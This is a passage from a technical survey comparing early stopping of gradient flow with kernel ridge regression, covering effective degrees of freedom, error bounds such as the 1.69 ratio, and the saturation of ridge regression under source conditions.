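| 1 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 0.76 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 0.26 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 4.63 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| no limit | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

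Between t = 10 and t = 100, the training error falls by 0.24 while the in-sample error rises by 0.25.

If the noise variance σ² is known, adding (2σ²/n) df to the training error gives an unbiased estimate of the in-sample error without setting any data aside. This is Mallows's C_p formula, which *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) presents for any linear smoother.

Efron extended the idea to yes-or-no outcomes. In one example, a two-parameter model predicted from distance whether a professional football player's field-goal kicks would succeed. It mispredicted 31% of the 100 kicks used to fit it, and Efron estimated that the true error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher. When he fitted the model to 20 of the kicks, this estimated gap, the optimism, was roughly five times as large, at 6.6 points.

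The correction is right on average, but not necessarily for a particular dataset. In a simulation, Efron fitted a logistic regression to each of 100 datasets of 20 observations. The error rate averaged 25.4% on the training data, while the true error rate averaged 34.2%. The estimates of this gap, the optimism, were nearly unbiased, but their correlation with the actual gap was −0.84, so the formula tended to predict a larger gap for datasets where the actual gap was smaller.

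### Two other counts

Several formulas for the effective number of parameters all give p for least squares, but they give different answers for a smoother that shrinks. Statisticians use them for different purposes. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) describe two alternatives to tr S in *A U-turn on Double Descent*.

The variance count, tr(SSᵀ), measures how much the fitted values vary with the noise. The variances of the n fitted values add up to σ² tr(SSᵀ). For gradient flow, this total is σ² times the sum of the squared shrinkage factors, which is n times the variance term in the previous section. Curth and colleagues adapt this count to measure complexity at new inputs, since one can calculate a prediction's variance at any input.

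The residual count, tr(2S − SSᵀ), is useful for estimating σ². The residual vector is (I − S)y, and its expected squared length is

σ²(n − tr(2S − SSᵀ)) + ‖(I − S)g(X)‖².

The last term is the squared bias summed over the training inputs. If it is small, dividing the squared length of the residual by n − tr(2S − SSᵀ) gives a good estimate of σ². For least squares, the divisor is n − p. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* gives an example in which a fourth-degree polynomial, with five coefficients, is fitted to 20 points with noise variance 2. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by 15 instead of 20 raises the estimate from 1.99 to 2.65. This is too high here, but the method is unbiased when the polynomial can match the true function.

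For gradient flow, the residual count is simply the ordinary df at twice the training time. S is symmetric, so SSᵀ = S², and its eigenvalues are the squares of the shrinkage factors. If q_i = 1 − exp(−t s_i), then

2q_i − q_i² = 1 − (1 − q_i)² = 1 − exp(−2t s_i).

This is the shrinkage factor at time 2t. Summing over i gives

tr(2S − SSᵀ) = df(2t).

The variance count is therefore 2df(t) − df(2t), so the function df determines all three counts. The same argument works for gradient descent with a constant step size, where the residual count after k steps equals df after 2k steps.

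In the running example the three counts are:

| Training time t | Variance count tr(SSᵀ) | Ordinary df, tr S | Residual count tr(2S − SSᵀ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.89 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 3.01 | 3.41 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 4.39 | 4.63 | 4.86 |

The ordinary df is halfway between the other two. Its distance from each is Σ q_i(1 − q_i), which is largest when many directions are about half fitted and zero when every factor is 0 or 1.

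At t = 10, using 3.41 instead of 3.81 as the effective number of parameters makes the estimate of the noise variance too low. The expected squared length of the residual is 1.32, of which 1.19 comes from noise and 0.13 from bias. Dividing the noise part by 5 − 3.81 = 1.19 gives the true variance of 1, whereas dividing it by 5 − 3.41 = 1.59 gives 0.75.

### How the count grows with training time

The eigenvalues of many kernels fall roughly as a power of their rank. Suppose that s_i = i^(−a) with a greater than 1, and that there are infinitely many eigenvalues. Since the shrinkage factors fall smoothly with i, an integral approximates their sum:

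df(t) ≈ ∫₀^∞ (1 − exp(−t x^(−a))) dx.

Substituting u = t x^(−a) gives

t^(1/a) × (1/a) ∫₀^∞ (1 − e^(−u)) u^(−1/a − 1) du,

and integrating by parts turns this into t^(1/a) ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) u^(−1/a) du. The remaining integral is the gamma function at 1 − 1/a, so

df(t) ≈ Γ(1 − 1/a) t^(1/a).

The factors decrease with i and never exceed 1, so the sum is less than the integral by at most 1. If the eigenvalues are c i^(−a) for some constant c, ct replaces t.

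The power t^(1/a) is roughly the number of eigenvalues above the soft threshold 1/t. The gamma factor, which is always greater than 1, corrects for directions the model has only partly fitted.

For a = 2, Γ(1/2) = √π ≈ 1.77, so df(t) ≈ 1.77√t, and training must last four times as long to double df(t). At t = 100 the formula gives 17.7, and the exact sum is 17.2. Only ten eigenvalues are at or above 1/t = 0.01, and their factors add up to 8.9. The other 8.3 comes from the smaller eigenvalues, none of which has a factor above 0.57. Almost half of the model's effective complexity is therefore spread over many directions that it has learned only partly.

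The same sum appears in a problem about balls landing at random in boxes. If box i receives balls at an average rate s_i, it contains at least one ball by time t with probability 1 − exp(−t s_i), so df(t) is the expected number of occupied boxes. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, prove the growth law for this number and show that it also holds when the rates follow a power law only up to a slowly changing factor, such as a logarithm.

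Their results also show that df(2t) − df(t), the variance of the number of occupied boxes, grows in proportion to df(t) under a power law as training continues. For a = 2, the residual count approaches 1.41 times df(t), and the variance count approaches 0.59 times df(t). If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the difference instead tends to 1, so each doubling of the training time eventually adds only one degree of freedom.

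A real kernel matrix has only n eigenvalues, so df can never exceed n. With s_i = i^(−a) the smallest eigenvalue is n^(−a), and the growth law fails once t is comparable to n^a. For n = 100 and a = 2, this happens around t = 10,000:

| Training time t | Growth law 1.77√t | Actual df with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 | 56.0 | 45.8 |
| 10,000 | 177.2 | 90.9 |

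The law is already 22% too high at t = 1,000, because it includes small contributions from eigenvalues beyond the hundredth, and K/n has only 100. The smallest eigenvalues of K/n may also not follow a power law, because they can be far from the population eigenvalues even when n is large.

### Why the count does not depend on the target

The sum Σ (1 − exp(−t s_i)) depends on the eigenvalues and the training time, but not on the labels or the target function. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, make the same point about linear smoothers in general, for which the trace of S depends on the inputs and the model's settings but not on the labels. In the patient example, one could calculate df before the laboratory had measured any protein concentrations.

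The effective parameter count df therefore does not measure how well the kernel suits the problem. Suppose again that the target's largest squared component, 36, belongs to the smallest eigenvalue, and that its smallest, 0.01, belongs to the largest. At t = 6, df is still 3.09 and the optimism is still 1.24. But the expected in-sample error rises from 1.60 to 7.99, because the model has fitted only 6% of the target's largest component. The expected training error also rises, from 0.37 to 6.75, so it does reflect the poor fit. Judging a model requires both the training error and df.

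The formula also assumes that the training time was chosen without using the labels. If someone picks the stopping time that best fits some of the labels, the smoothing matrix depends on the labels through t, and the sum of the shrinkage factors no longer exactly equals the covariance that determines the optimism. A similar problem arises in a neural network whose NTK changes during training, because the change depends on the labels.

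### The count at the end of training

If training continues without limit, every factor with a positive eigenvalue tends to 1, so df tends to the number of positive eigenvalues. For a linear model with p independent features and p less than n, this number is p, as in ordinary least squares. But many kernels, including the Gaussian kernel, are positive definite, which means that all n eigenvalues are positive whenever the training inputs are distinct, and df then tends to n.

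Curth and colleagues prove that the variance count, the ordinary df and the residual count all equal n for any linear smoother that fits every label exactly, whatever the labels are. This is because Sy can equal y for every possible y only if S is the identity matrix. Patil and colleagues find that df is also n for nonlinear methods if f(x_i) always equals y_i, because each covariance in the definition of df is then σ².

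For an interpolating model, df = n correctly measures optimism, because every such model has the same gap of 2σ² between its training and in-sample errors. For the same reason, df can't be used to compare interpolating models at new inputs. Allerbo and Schön compare three kernel ridge regression fits to the same data, using Gaussian kernels with different widths and penalties. All three have the same df and pass through every training point, but only one gives reasonable predictions between the points. The other two are badly wrong there.

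## How closely does early stopping match ridge regression?

Early stopping and ridge regression both shrink the fit along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, most strongly where the eigenvalue is small. They almost always give different fits, but Ali and colleagues proved that, when the stopping time is matched to the ridge penalty, the expected error of gradient flow on the training inputs is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. Some researchers treat the two as the same method because they shrink the fit in similar ways. For example, *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) describes them as "theoretically equivalent".

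### The two filters side by side

The fitted values of ridge regression on the training inputs are K(K + nλI)⁻¹y. Since Ku_i = n s_i u_i, ridge regression multiplies the component of the labels along u_i by s_i/(s_i + λ). Gradient flow multiplies the same component by 1 − exp(−t s_i).

For small eigenvalues these factors are close to s_i/λ and t s_i, which agree if λ = 1/t. With this choice, the fraction of the labels that remains unfitted along a direction with eigenvalue s is

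- 1/(1 + ts) for ridge regression
- 1/exp(ts) for gradient flow.

Allerbo points out that 1 + ts is the first-order Taylor approximation of exp(ts). Since exp(ts) is larger, gradient flow fits more of the labels than ridge regression does in every direction with a positive eigenvalue, and so has more effective degrees of freedom. The table shows this for the running example, along with the expected squared distance from the target on the training inputs. The target and the noise variance of 1 are the same as before.

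| Training time t | Penalty λ = 1/t | df, gradient flow | df, ridge | Error, gradient flow | Error, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.41 | 3.02 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.63 | 4.28 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

At t = 1 both models underfit, and gradient flow does better because it has learned more. At the two later times it does worse because it has fitted more noise. At their best settings, the two methods have nearly equal errors, 0.589 for ridge regression with λ near 0.09 and 0.603 for gradient flow stopped near t = 6.

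The two factors differ by at most 0.204, and the difference is largest when ts is about 2.5. For example, at t = 10, gradient flow fits 92% of the labels' component along the direction with eigenvalue 0.25, while ridge regression fits only 71%. Squaring 0.204 gives Allerbo's bound for kernel models, under which the squared distance between the two vectors of fitted values at λ = 1/t is at most 0.0415 times the squared length of y. The distance is therefore at most about a fifth of the length of y, and it gets that large only if the labels lie entirely along directions with eigenvalues near 2.5/t.

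### Gradient flow as ridge regression with many penalties

A smaller λ would give ridge regression more degrees of freedom. To match the 3.41 that gradient flow has at t = 10, λ must be near 0.053 instead of 0.1. But the two models still divide this total differently:

| Eigenvalue s | Gradient flow, t = 10 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Ridge, λ = 0.053 | Penalty that matches gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
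| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.077 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.095 |
| Sum of factors | 3.41 | 3.02 | 3.41 | |

When the two methods' filter factors have equal sums, ridge regression fits less than early stopping along the three leading directions and more along the last two. Its filter changes more gradually from large eigenvalues to small ones.

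The last column comes from setting the two factors equal, s/(s + λ) = 1 − exp(−ts), and solving for λ:

λ = s/(exp(ts) − 1).

The right-hand side falls as s grows, because (exp(ts) − 1)/s = t + t²s/2 + … rises. Different positive eigenvalues therefore need different penalties, so no single λ can reproduce the gradient flow fit unless all the positive eigenvalues are equal.

However, gradient flow does solve a ridge problem in which each direction has its own penalty. Let v_1, v_2, … be the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ/n, which are the directions in parameter space that correspond to the u_i. Ali and colleagues show that the parameters at time t are the unique minimiser of

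(1/n) Σ_j (y_j − φ(x_j)·θ)² + Σ_i p_i (v_i·θ)², where p_i = s_i/(exp(t s_i) − 1).

A penalty p_i along v_i gives a shrinkage factor of s_i/(s_i + p_i). Gradient flow stopped at time t has the shrinkage factor 1 − exp(−t s_i), which matches a penalty of p_i = s_i/(exp(t s_i) − 1). For k steps of gradient descent with step size η below 1/s_1, the matching penalty is s_i/((1 − ηs_i)^(−k) − 1).

For eigenvalues well below 1/t, gradient flow closely matches ridge regression with penalty 1/t. For larger eigenvalues its effective penalty falls off exponentially, so it leaves the leading directions almost unpenalised.

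### Ridge regression as an average over stopping times

The link also works in the other direction. Suppose the stopping time T is random, with the exponential density λ exp(−λT), so its mean is 1/λ. The average shrinkage factor is then

∫₀^∞ λ exp(−λT)(1 − exp(−Ts)) dT = 1 − λ/(λ + s) = s/(s + λ).

The ridge fit is therefore the average of the fits along the gradient flow path, with exponentially decreasing weights. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, credits this identity to Tibshirani and gives it a physical interpretation. If gradient flow restarts from zero at random times with rate λ, the long-run average of its parameters is the ridge solution. This holds at every eigenvalue only if the times between restarts are exponentially distributed. Restarts at fixed intervals give a different filter.

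The identity also explains why ridge regression with λ = 1/t fits less than gradient flow stopped at time t. The gradient flow factor rises more and more slowly with time, so its average over random times with mean t is lower than its value at time t.

At λ = 1/t, the degrees of freedom of ridge regression are likewise the average of df(T), the degrees of freedom of gradient flow at time T, over an exponential distribution of T with mean t. For a power-law spectrum with exponent a, df(T) is about Γ(1 − 1/a) T^(1/a), and the average of T^(1/a) is Γ(1 + 1/a) t^(1/a). Ridge regression therefore has about Γ(1 + 1/a) times the degrees of freedom of gradient flow at time t, and both counts grow as t^(1/a). The ratio is 0.886 for a = 2 and at least 0.885 for every a > 1, so the two methods differ in effective complexity by at most about 12%.

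### Why the error is at most 1.69 times larger

The bound of Ali and colleagues follows from two inequalities that hold for every x ≥ 0:

- exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x)
- 1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 × x/(1 + x).

The first inequality holds because exp(x) is at least 1 + x. Ali and colleagues found the constant in the second by numerically maximising (1 − exp(−x))(1 + x)/x, which peaks near x = 1.8.

Now set λ = 1/t and x = t s_i. With b_i the component of the target along u_i, the contributions of direction i to the expected squared distance from the target, before dividing by n, are

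- gradient flow: exp(−2x) b_i² + (1 − exp(−x))² σ²
- ridge regression: b_i²/(1 + x)² + (x/(1 + x))² σ².

The first inequality implies that the squared bias of gradient flow is no larger than that of ridge regression, and the second implies that its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The error in each direction, and therefore the total error, is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. The bound holds for any target, noise level and eigenvalues, and at every training time. Dividing each direction's contribution by n s_i gives the squared error in the parameters along v_i, so the same bound applies to the parameters.

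The worst case is a dataset with no signal and all its eigenvalues near 1.8/t. In most problems the eigenvalues are spread out, and directions that contain only noise and have eigenvalues much larger or smaller than this contribute nearly the same error under both methods.

No similar bound holds in the opposite direction. The squared bias of ridge regression exceeds that of gradient flow by a factor of (exp(x)/(1 + x))², which grows without limit as x increases and is about 119 for the eigenvalue 4 at t = 1. Ridge regression can therefore have a much larger error if the target is concentrated on the leading directions, and the gap can widen with more data. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) concludes that implicit regularisation, such as early stopping, dominates explicit regularisation.

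### New inputs, best settings and a simulation

For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the bound only on average over targets. They assume the true function is f(x) = φ(x)·θ*, where θ* is a random vector whose components are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance τ². The products of errors along different v_i then average to zero, so the expected error at new inputs is a weighted sum of the squared parameter errors in each direction. The weights are the same for both methods, so the direction-by-direction comparison still works. For a single fixed target, errors along different directions can reinforce or cancel each other at a new input, and Ali and colleagues could not determine whether the 1.69 bound still holds.

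On average over such targets, they also compared the methods when each uses its best setting. The lowest error of gradient flow is then between 1 and 1.2147 times the lowest error of ridge regression, whether they measure it on the parameters, the training inputs or new inputs. The proof sets the training time to 1/λ*, where λ* is the best ridge penalty. With x = s/λ*, the ratio of the two errors in a single direction is

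1 + (1 − (1 + x) exp(−x))²/x.

This ratio is close to 1 when x is very small or very large, and it peaks at 1.2147 near x = 3.2. The true worst-case ratio is lower, because the overall ratio could reach 1.2147 at this training time only if all the relevant eigenvalues were equal, and then a different training time would match ridge regression exactly.

Ali and colleagues found closer agreement than the theory guarantees in their main simulation, which used 500 examples and 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features. The noise variance and the expected squared length of θ* were both 1, and they computed the average errors for 200 settings of each method. At λ = 1/t, the error of gradient flow was never more than 1.2164 times that of ridge regression. The lowest errors of the two methods were within 0.4% of each other.

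When they instead paired fits whose parameter vectors had the same expected squared length, the largest ratio fell to 1.0050. Across all their simulations, which included correlated features, heavy-tailed features and more examples than features, the largest ratio was about 1.42 with λ = 1/t and 1.04 with equal lengths. Much of the gap at λ = 1/t therefore comes from how the settings are paired. Ali and colleagues had no theory explaining why pairing by length works so well.

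### Why tuned ridge regression is unbeatable when the signal has no preferred direction

The best shrinkage factor for direction i is b_i²/(b_i² + σ²), as the section on filters showed. If the components of θ* all have variance τ², then b_i² is on average nτ²s_i, and the best factor is

nτ²s_i/(nτ²s_i + σ²) = s_i/(s_i + λ*), with λ* = σ²/(nτ²).

This is exactly the ridge factor, with the same penalty in every direction, so one value of λ is optimal for all directions. To match it, gradient flow would need to train for time ln(1 + s_i/λ*)/s_i in direction i. This time is shorter for larger eigenvalues, so any single stopping time is a compromise.

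Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2021), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, restate the known general result that, on average over such targets, no method that works through shrinkage factors can beat ridge regression with λ = λ*. Ali and colleagues note that if the target and the noise are also normally distributed, this ridge fit has the lowest average error of any method, because it is the Bayes estimator, the average of the possible targets given the data.

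This advantage depends on the assumption about the signal. Ali and colleagues show that gradient flow stopped at time t is itself a Bayes estimator, but for targets whose component along v_i has variance

(σ²/n)(exp(t s_i) − 1)/s_i.

This is about σ²t/n for small eigenvalues and grows exponentially with s_i. Gradient flow is therefore the best method if the target is strongly concentrated on the leading directions in this way.

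The result also assumes that one can choose λ exactly, but in practice people try a limited number of settings and keep the best one. Richards and colleagues compared k gradient descent iterates with k ridge penalties spaced evenly up to 1. They measured each method by its excess error, which is the error of its best candidate minus the error of ridge regression with λ = λ*. If the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank with an exponent below 1 and the signal is strong, the excess error of gradient descent can be smaller than that of ridge regression by an arbitrarily large factor. With an exponent above 1, the reverse can happen.

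A strong signal makes λ* small, and an evenly spaced grid has few penalties near zero. The stopping times ηk correspond to penalties 1/(ηk), which get closer together as training continues. The advantage of gradient descent is therefore partly due to the choice of grid. A large ratio of excess errors can also correspond to a small difference in total error if both methods are close to the optimum.

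### Combining a penalty with early stopping

Gradient descent can also minimise the ridge objective itself. After k steps its shrinkage factor is

(s/(s + λ)) × (1 − (1 − η(s + λ))^k),

which rises from zero to the ridge factor. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, analysed this procedure for targets with no preferred direction. They proved three results about its average error at new inputs:

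- Without a penalty, gradient descent never matches tuned ridge regression at any stopping time, except in trivial cases such as a kernel matrix whose positive eigenvalues are all equal.
- If λ is at least λ* and η is at most 1/(s_1 + λ), the error falls with every step.
- If λ = λ*, the error approaches that of tuned ridge regression as training continues.

In the second result, the variance still rises with training, but the bias falls faster, so the error does not follow the usual pattern of falling and then rising. When λ is at or above λ*, the factor in each direction starts below its best value, s/(s + λ*), and never exceeds it, so stopping early only leaves useful signal unfitted. When λ is below λ*, the factors eventually become too large, and stopping early can help.

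Instead of choosing a stopping time, Stark and Steinberger estimate λ* from the data and then train for as long as computing resources allow. Estimating λ* takes about as much computation as a single ridge fit, while cross-validation over r candidate penalties takes roughly r times as much.

Their guarantees can fail if θ* points along the leading eigenvector of the feature covariance matrix, because such a signal has a preferred direction. For classification with noisy labels, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proves that an explicit penalty can reach an optimum that no finite stopping time attains.

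*Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (Hucker, Reiß and Stark, 2025) extends the 1.69 bound to gradient flow with a penalty. With penalty λ and stopping time t, the error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty λ + 1/t, so the regularisation from the penalty and from early stopping roughly adds up. This error is measured on the training inputs and includes the penalty term.

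Hucker and colleagues also studied conjugate gradients, a faster algorithm that many software packages use to solve ridge problems. Its shrinkage factors depend on the labels, so the simple comparison of filters no longer works. They still bound its error by a constant times that of gradient flow. The constant is at least 26, although the methods' error curves were much closer than that in their numerical examples.

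### Momentum

Momentum can bring early stopping closer to ridge regression. In the limit that Allerbo studied, the momentum strength stays fixed as the steps shrink, and momentum only speeds up training without changing its path. In *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) instead let the momentum strength approach 1 as the steps shrink. The parameters then move like a ball rolling downhill with friction.

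In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set the friction in each direction just above 2√s_i, the lowest value at which the fit does not oscillate. At this value, the shrinkage factor is

1 − (1 + t√s) exp(−t√s).

For small t√s this is about t²s/2, so the matching ridge penalty is λ = 2/t² instead of 1/t, and the model reaches a weakly regularised fit much sooner.

Wang and colleagues bound the ratio of errors by 1.54, and by 1.035 at the best settings when the signal has no preferred direction. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 500 features, the error of momentum flow was at most 1.11 times that of ridge regression along the whole path, compared with 1.37 times for plain gradient flow.

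These results depend on the friction. With much higher friction, training slows down and λ = 2/t² is no longer the right match. Standard momentum also uses the same friction in every direction, so the friction cannot be near 2√s_i for every eigenvalue s_i at once.

### Losses other than squared error

For other losses, the model's error no longer splits into independent directions. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a comparison that needs only a convex loss F whose gradient does not change too quickly. Logistic regression on fixed features is an example.

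Suppose gradient descent starts at zero and takes steps of size η, small enough that each one lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇F‖². Combining this with convexity shows that, for any reference vector z, every step brings the parameters closer to z whenever z has a lower loss than the final parameters. Adding up these inequalities over the steps cancels all the intermediate distances and gives

F(θ_t) − F(z) ≤ (1/2t)(‖z‖² − ‖θ_t − z‖²),

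where t is again the number of steps times η. The bracket is at most 2‖z‖² − ½‖θ_t‖². Moving the last term to the left and choosing the best z gives

F(θ_t) + (1/4t)‖θ_t‖² ≤ min over z of [F(z) + (1/t)‖z‖²].

The left-hand side is also, by definition, at least the minimum of F(z) + (1/4t)‖z‖². The penalised loss of the early-stopped model therefore lies between the minimum values of two ridge objectives whose penalties differ by a factor of four. When F is half the average squared error, these penalties correspond to λ = 1/(2t) and λ = 2/t in the convention used here, with λ = 1/t in between.

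This result is coarser than the 1.69 bound because it compares values of the training objective, not the fits. But Paik and colleagues also use their inequality to bound the prediction error of early-stopped logistic regression and similar models, and obtain the same rate as for ridge regularisation.

### An early test with neural tangent kernels

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared early stopping with ridge regression for infinite-width NTKs on image classification, using several training set sizes. For ridge regression, they added a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix. For early stopping, they followed gradient descent on the kernel model up to a chosen time.

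Stopping at time t gave results close to those of a penalty inversely proportional to t, as expected from λ = 1/t. In most cases, combining a penalty with early stopping gave the best validation result. A perfectly tuned penalty would have been enough on its own if the signal had no preferred direction, so the image labels may not satisfy that assumption.

Ridge regression with the NTK adds a penalty to the kernel matrix, which penalises the distance of the weights from their random starting values. Weight decay, the usual penalty in neural network training, instead pulls the weights towards zero. In the same study, weight decay consistently improved the accuracy of finite networks by one or two percentage points. Combining it with early stopping raised the accuracy of one convolutional network by a further 10 to 15 points, so the two are not interchangeable in real networks.

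## When does early stopping beat ridge, and when does it lose?

Early stopping beats ridge regression when the target lies mostly along the leading eigenvectors, and its advantage grows with the number of training examples n. Ridge regression wins when the target has no preferred direction, but only by a constant factor.

Both statements concern rates, meaning how fast the error falls as n grows. If the error falls as n^(−4/5), ten times as much data divides it by about 6.3. Except where the inputs are fixed, the error is the average squared distance from the target at new inputs, E[(g(x) − f(x))²].

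### Describing the kernel and the target with two numbers

The rate depends on both the kernel and the target, and theorists usually summarise each with one number.

Let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … be the population eigenvalues of the kernel. Under a power-law spectrum, μ_i falls as i^(−a), with a > 1. The larger a is, the fewer directions the model can learn in a given training time.

Let g_i be the target's component along the i-th eigenfunction of the kernel operator, scaled so that Σ g_i² is the average squared value of the target. The source condition r requires the sum

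Σ g_i² / μ_i^(2r)

to stay below a fixed constant. Dividing by a small eigenvalue makes a term large, so the target must have little signal along the directions with small eigenvalues. The larger r is, the stricter this requirement becomes.

For example, let a = 2, so the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The sum is finite if g_i² falls faster than i^(−(1+4r)), which is i^(−3) for r = 1/2 and i^(−9) for r = 2. At these rates, the third squared component is about 1/27 of the first for r = 1/2 and about 1/20,000 for r = 2. The case r = 1/2 is the earlier assumption that the target has the form φ(x)·θ* with a vector θ* of finite length.

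These two numbers determine the best possible rate. If gradient flow stops at time t, it has not yet fitted most of the signal along eigenfunctions with μ_i below 1/t. By the source condition, this missing signal is at most of order t^(−2r). The variance is of order σ²t^(1/a)/n, because the effective degrees of freedom grow as t^(1/a). The two terms are equal when

t = n^(a/(1+2ar)), which gives an error of order n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)).

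No method can achieve a faster rate on every problem with the same a and r. This calculation assumes that by time t the model has fitted the leading directions almost perfectly, which holds for gradient flow but not for ridge regression.

### Why ridge regression saturates

Along a direction whose eigenvalue s is well above λ, ridge regression leaves about λ/s of the signal unfitted, while gradient flow leaves exp(−ts). In the running example, with λ = 1/t = 0.1, ridge regression leaves a fraction 0.024 of the signal unfitted along the direction with eigenvalue 4, while gradient flow leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

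The squared bias of ridge regression is therefore at least of order λ², however easy the target is. Lowering λ reduces this bias but lets in more noise from the directions with small eigenvalues, so the variance grows as λ^(−1/a)/n. The best compromise is λ = n^(−a/(1+2a)), which gives an error of order n^(−2a/(1+2a)). This rate does not depend on r. Gradient flow achieves the same rate at r = 1, but ridge regression does not improve when the target is easier than that. Theorists call this saturation.

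For a = 2 and r = 2, the error falls as n^(−8/9) for gradient flow and as n^(−4/5) for the best-tuned ridge regression. To divide the error by ten, gradient flow needs about 13 times as much data and ridge regression about 18 times as much.

The gap is widest for a target that lies entirely along the first eigenvector. Suppose that s_i = i^(−2), the noise variance is 1 and the average squared value of the target is also 1. The lowest expected errors on the training inputs are then:

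| Examples n | Gradient flow, best t | Ridge regression, best λ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00021 | 0.00080 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.000021 | 8.3 |

With a million examples, gradient flow can stop at about t = 8, because by then it has fitted the signal almost completely. Ridge regression needs a penalty of about 0.002 to fit the signal well enough, which gives it a variance count of 16.7, compared with 2.5 for gradient flow.

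Researchers had conjectured for decades that no choice of penalty could avoid saturation. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2024) proves this for power-law spectra, assuming that the kernel is slightly smoother than continuous, the inputs lie in a bounded region and the noise variance never drops to zero. If r is at least 1, the error of ridge regression is at least of order n^(−2a/(1+2a)) for any penalty that shrinks to zero as n grows. This bound holds for every fixed nonzero target, not just the worst one.

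Their proof bounds the squared bias from below by a multiple of λ² and the variance from below by a multiple of λ^(−1/a)/n. The variance was harder to bound because approximation errors in a lower bound must vanish relative to the main term, whereas in an upper bound they can be as large as that term.

Li and colleagues also tested the kernel min(x, x') on the interval from 0 to 1, for which a = 2. The target was the second eigenfunction, which satisfies the source condition for every r. They set the penalty λ to the value that would be best for an assumed r, stopped gradient flow at t = 1/λ, and measured the convergence rate using 100 trials at each sample size. For ridge regression, the rate exponent peaked at 0.80 for r = 1, as the theory predicts, and fell to 0.54 for r = 1.75. For gradient flow, it rose steadily from 0.74 at r = 0.75 to 0.85 at r = 1.75.

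Saturation occurs when r exceeds a method's qualification, which is 1 for ridge regression and unlimited for gradient flow. Running ridge regression a second time on the residuals squares the unfitted fraction and raises the qualification to 2.

### Saturation in high dimensions

These results hold the input dimension d fixed while n grows. Lu, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2024), instead let n grow as a power of d. They study kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, with inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. For certain powers of d, ridge regression can already converge more slowly than gradient flow when r is above 1/2. Gradient flow still achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

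When n grows as d² and r = 1, their formulas give an error of order 1/n for gradient flow and n^(−3/4) for ridge regression. If d were fixed, ridge regression would not yet fall behind at r = 1.

The difference arises because the kernel's eigenvalues on a high-dimensional sphere fall into blocks. The constant function has an eigenvalue of order 1, and the d linear functions have eigenvalues of order 1/d. Gradient flow can fit the constant part of the target by a time of order log d, when it has barely begun to fit the linear functions. Ridge regression needs a small penalty to fit the constant part accurately, and that penalty also lets it fit noise along all d linear directions.

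### A bound for every target

Ali and colleagues proved their 1.69 bound at new inputs only on average over targets with no preferred direction. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues remove this restriction, showing that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor. Their constant is larger than 1.69 and unspecified.

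Their bound splits the directions at a critical index k*. With t the number of steps times the step size, k* is the smallest k for which

1/t + (1/n) Σ_{i>k} μ_i ≥ c μ_{k+1},

where c is a constant of at least 1. The left-hand side at k = k* is the effective regularisation, written λ̃. It consists of the usual 1/t and the tail mass, which is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, divided by n.

The tail mass matters because many weak directions contribute to the kernel matrix K. If there are enough of them, the weak features of any two training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so these directions together add roughly a multiple of the identity to K. This acts like a ridge penalty, except that its size is set by the kernel and the data, and longer training cannot remove it.

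The effective dimension is

D = k* + Σ_{i>k*} (μ_i/λ̃)².

D counts each direction up to k* as one and each later direction as a fraction, much like the variance count. For a = 2, n = 1,000, t = 100 and c = 1, the critical index k* is 9, the effective regularisation is 0.0101 and D is about 12.8. The tail mass contributes only 0.0001 to the effective regularisation because the eigenvalues fall quickly.

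The error of gradient descent is then at most a constant times

Σ_{i≤k*} (λ̃/μ_i)² g_i² + Σ_{i>k*} g_i² + σ²D/n.

The first term is the bias along the strong directions, the second is the signal along the weak directions, and the third is the variance. Earlier work showed that the error of ridge regression is of exactly this order, with λ in place of 1/t. Gradient descent therefore cannot do much worse than ridge regression with λ = 1/t, and may do far better.

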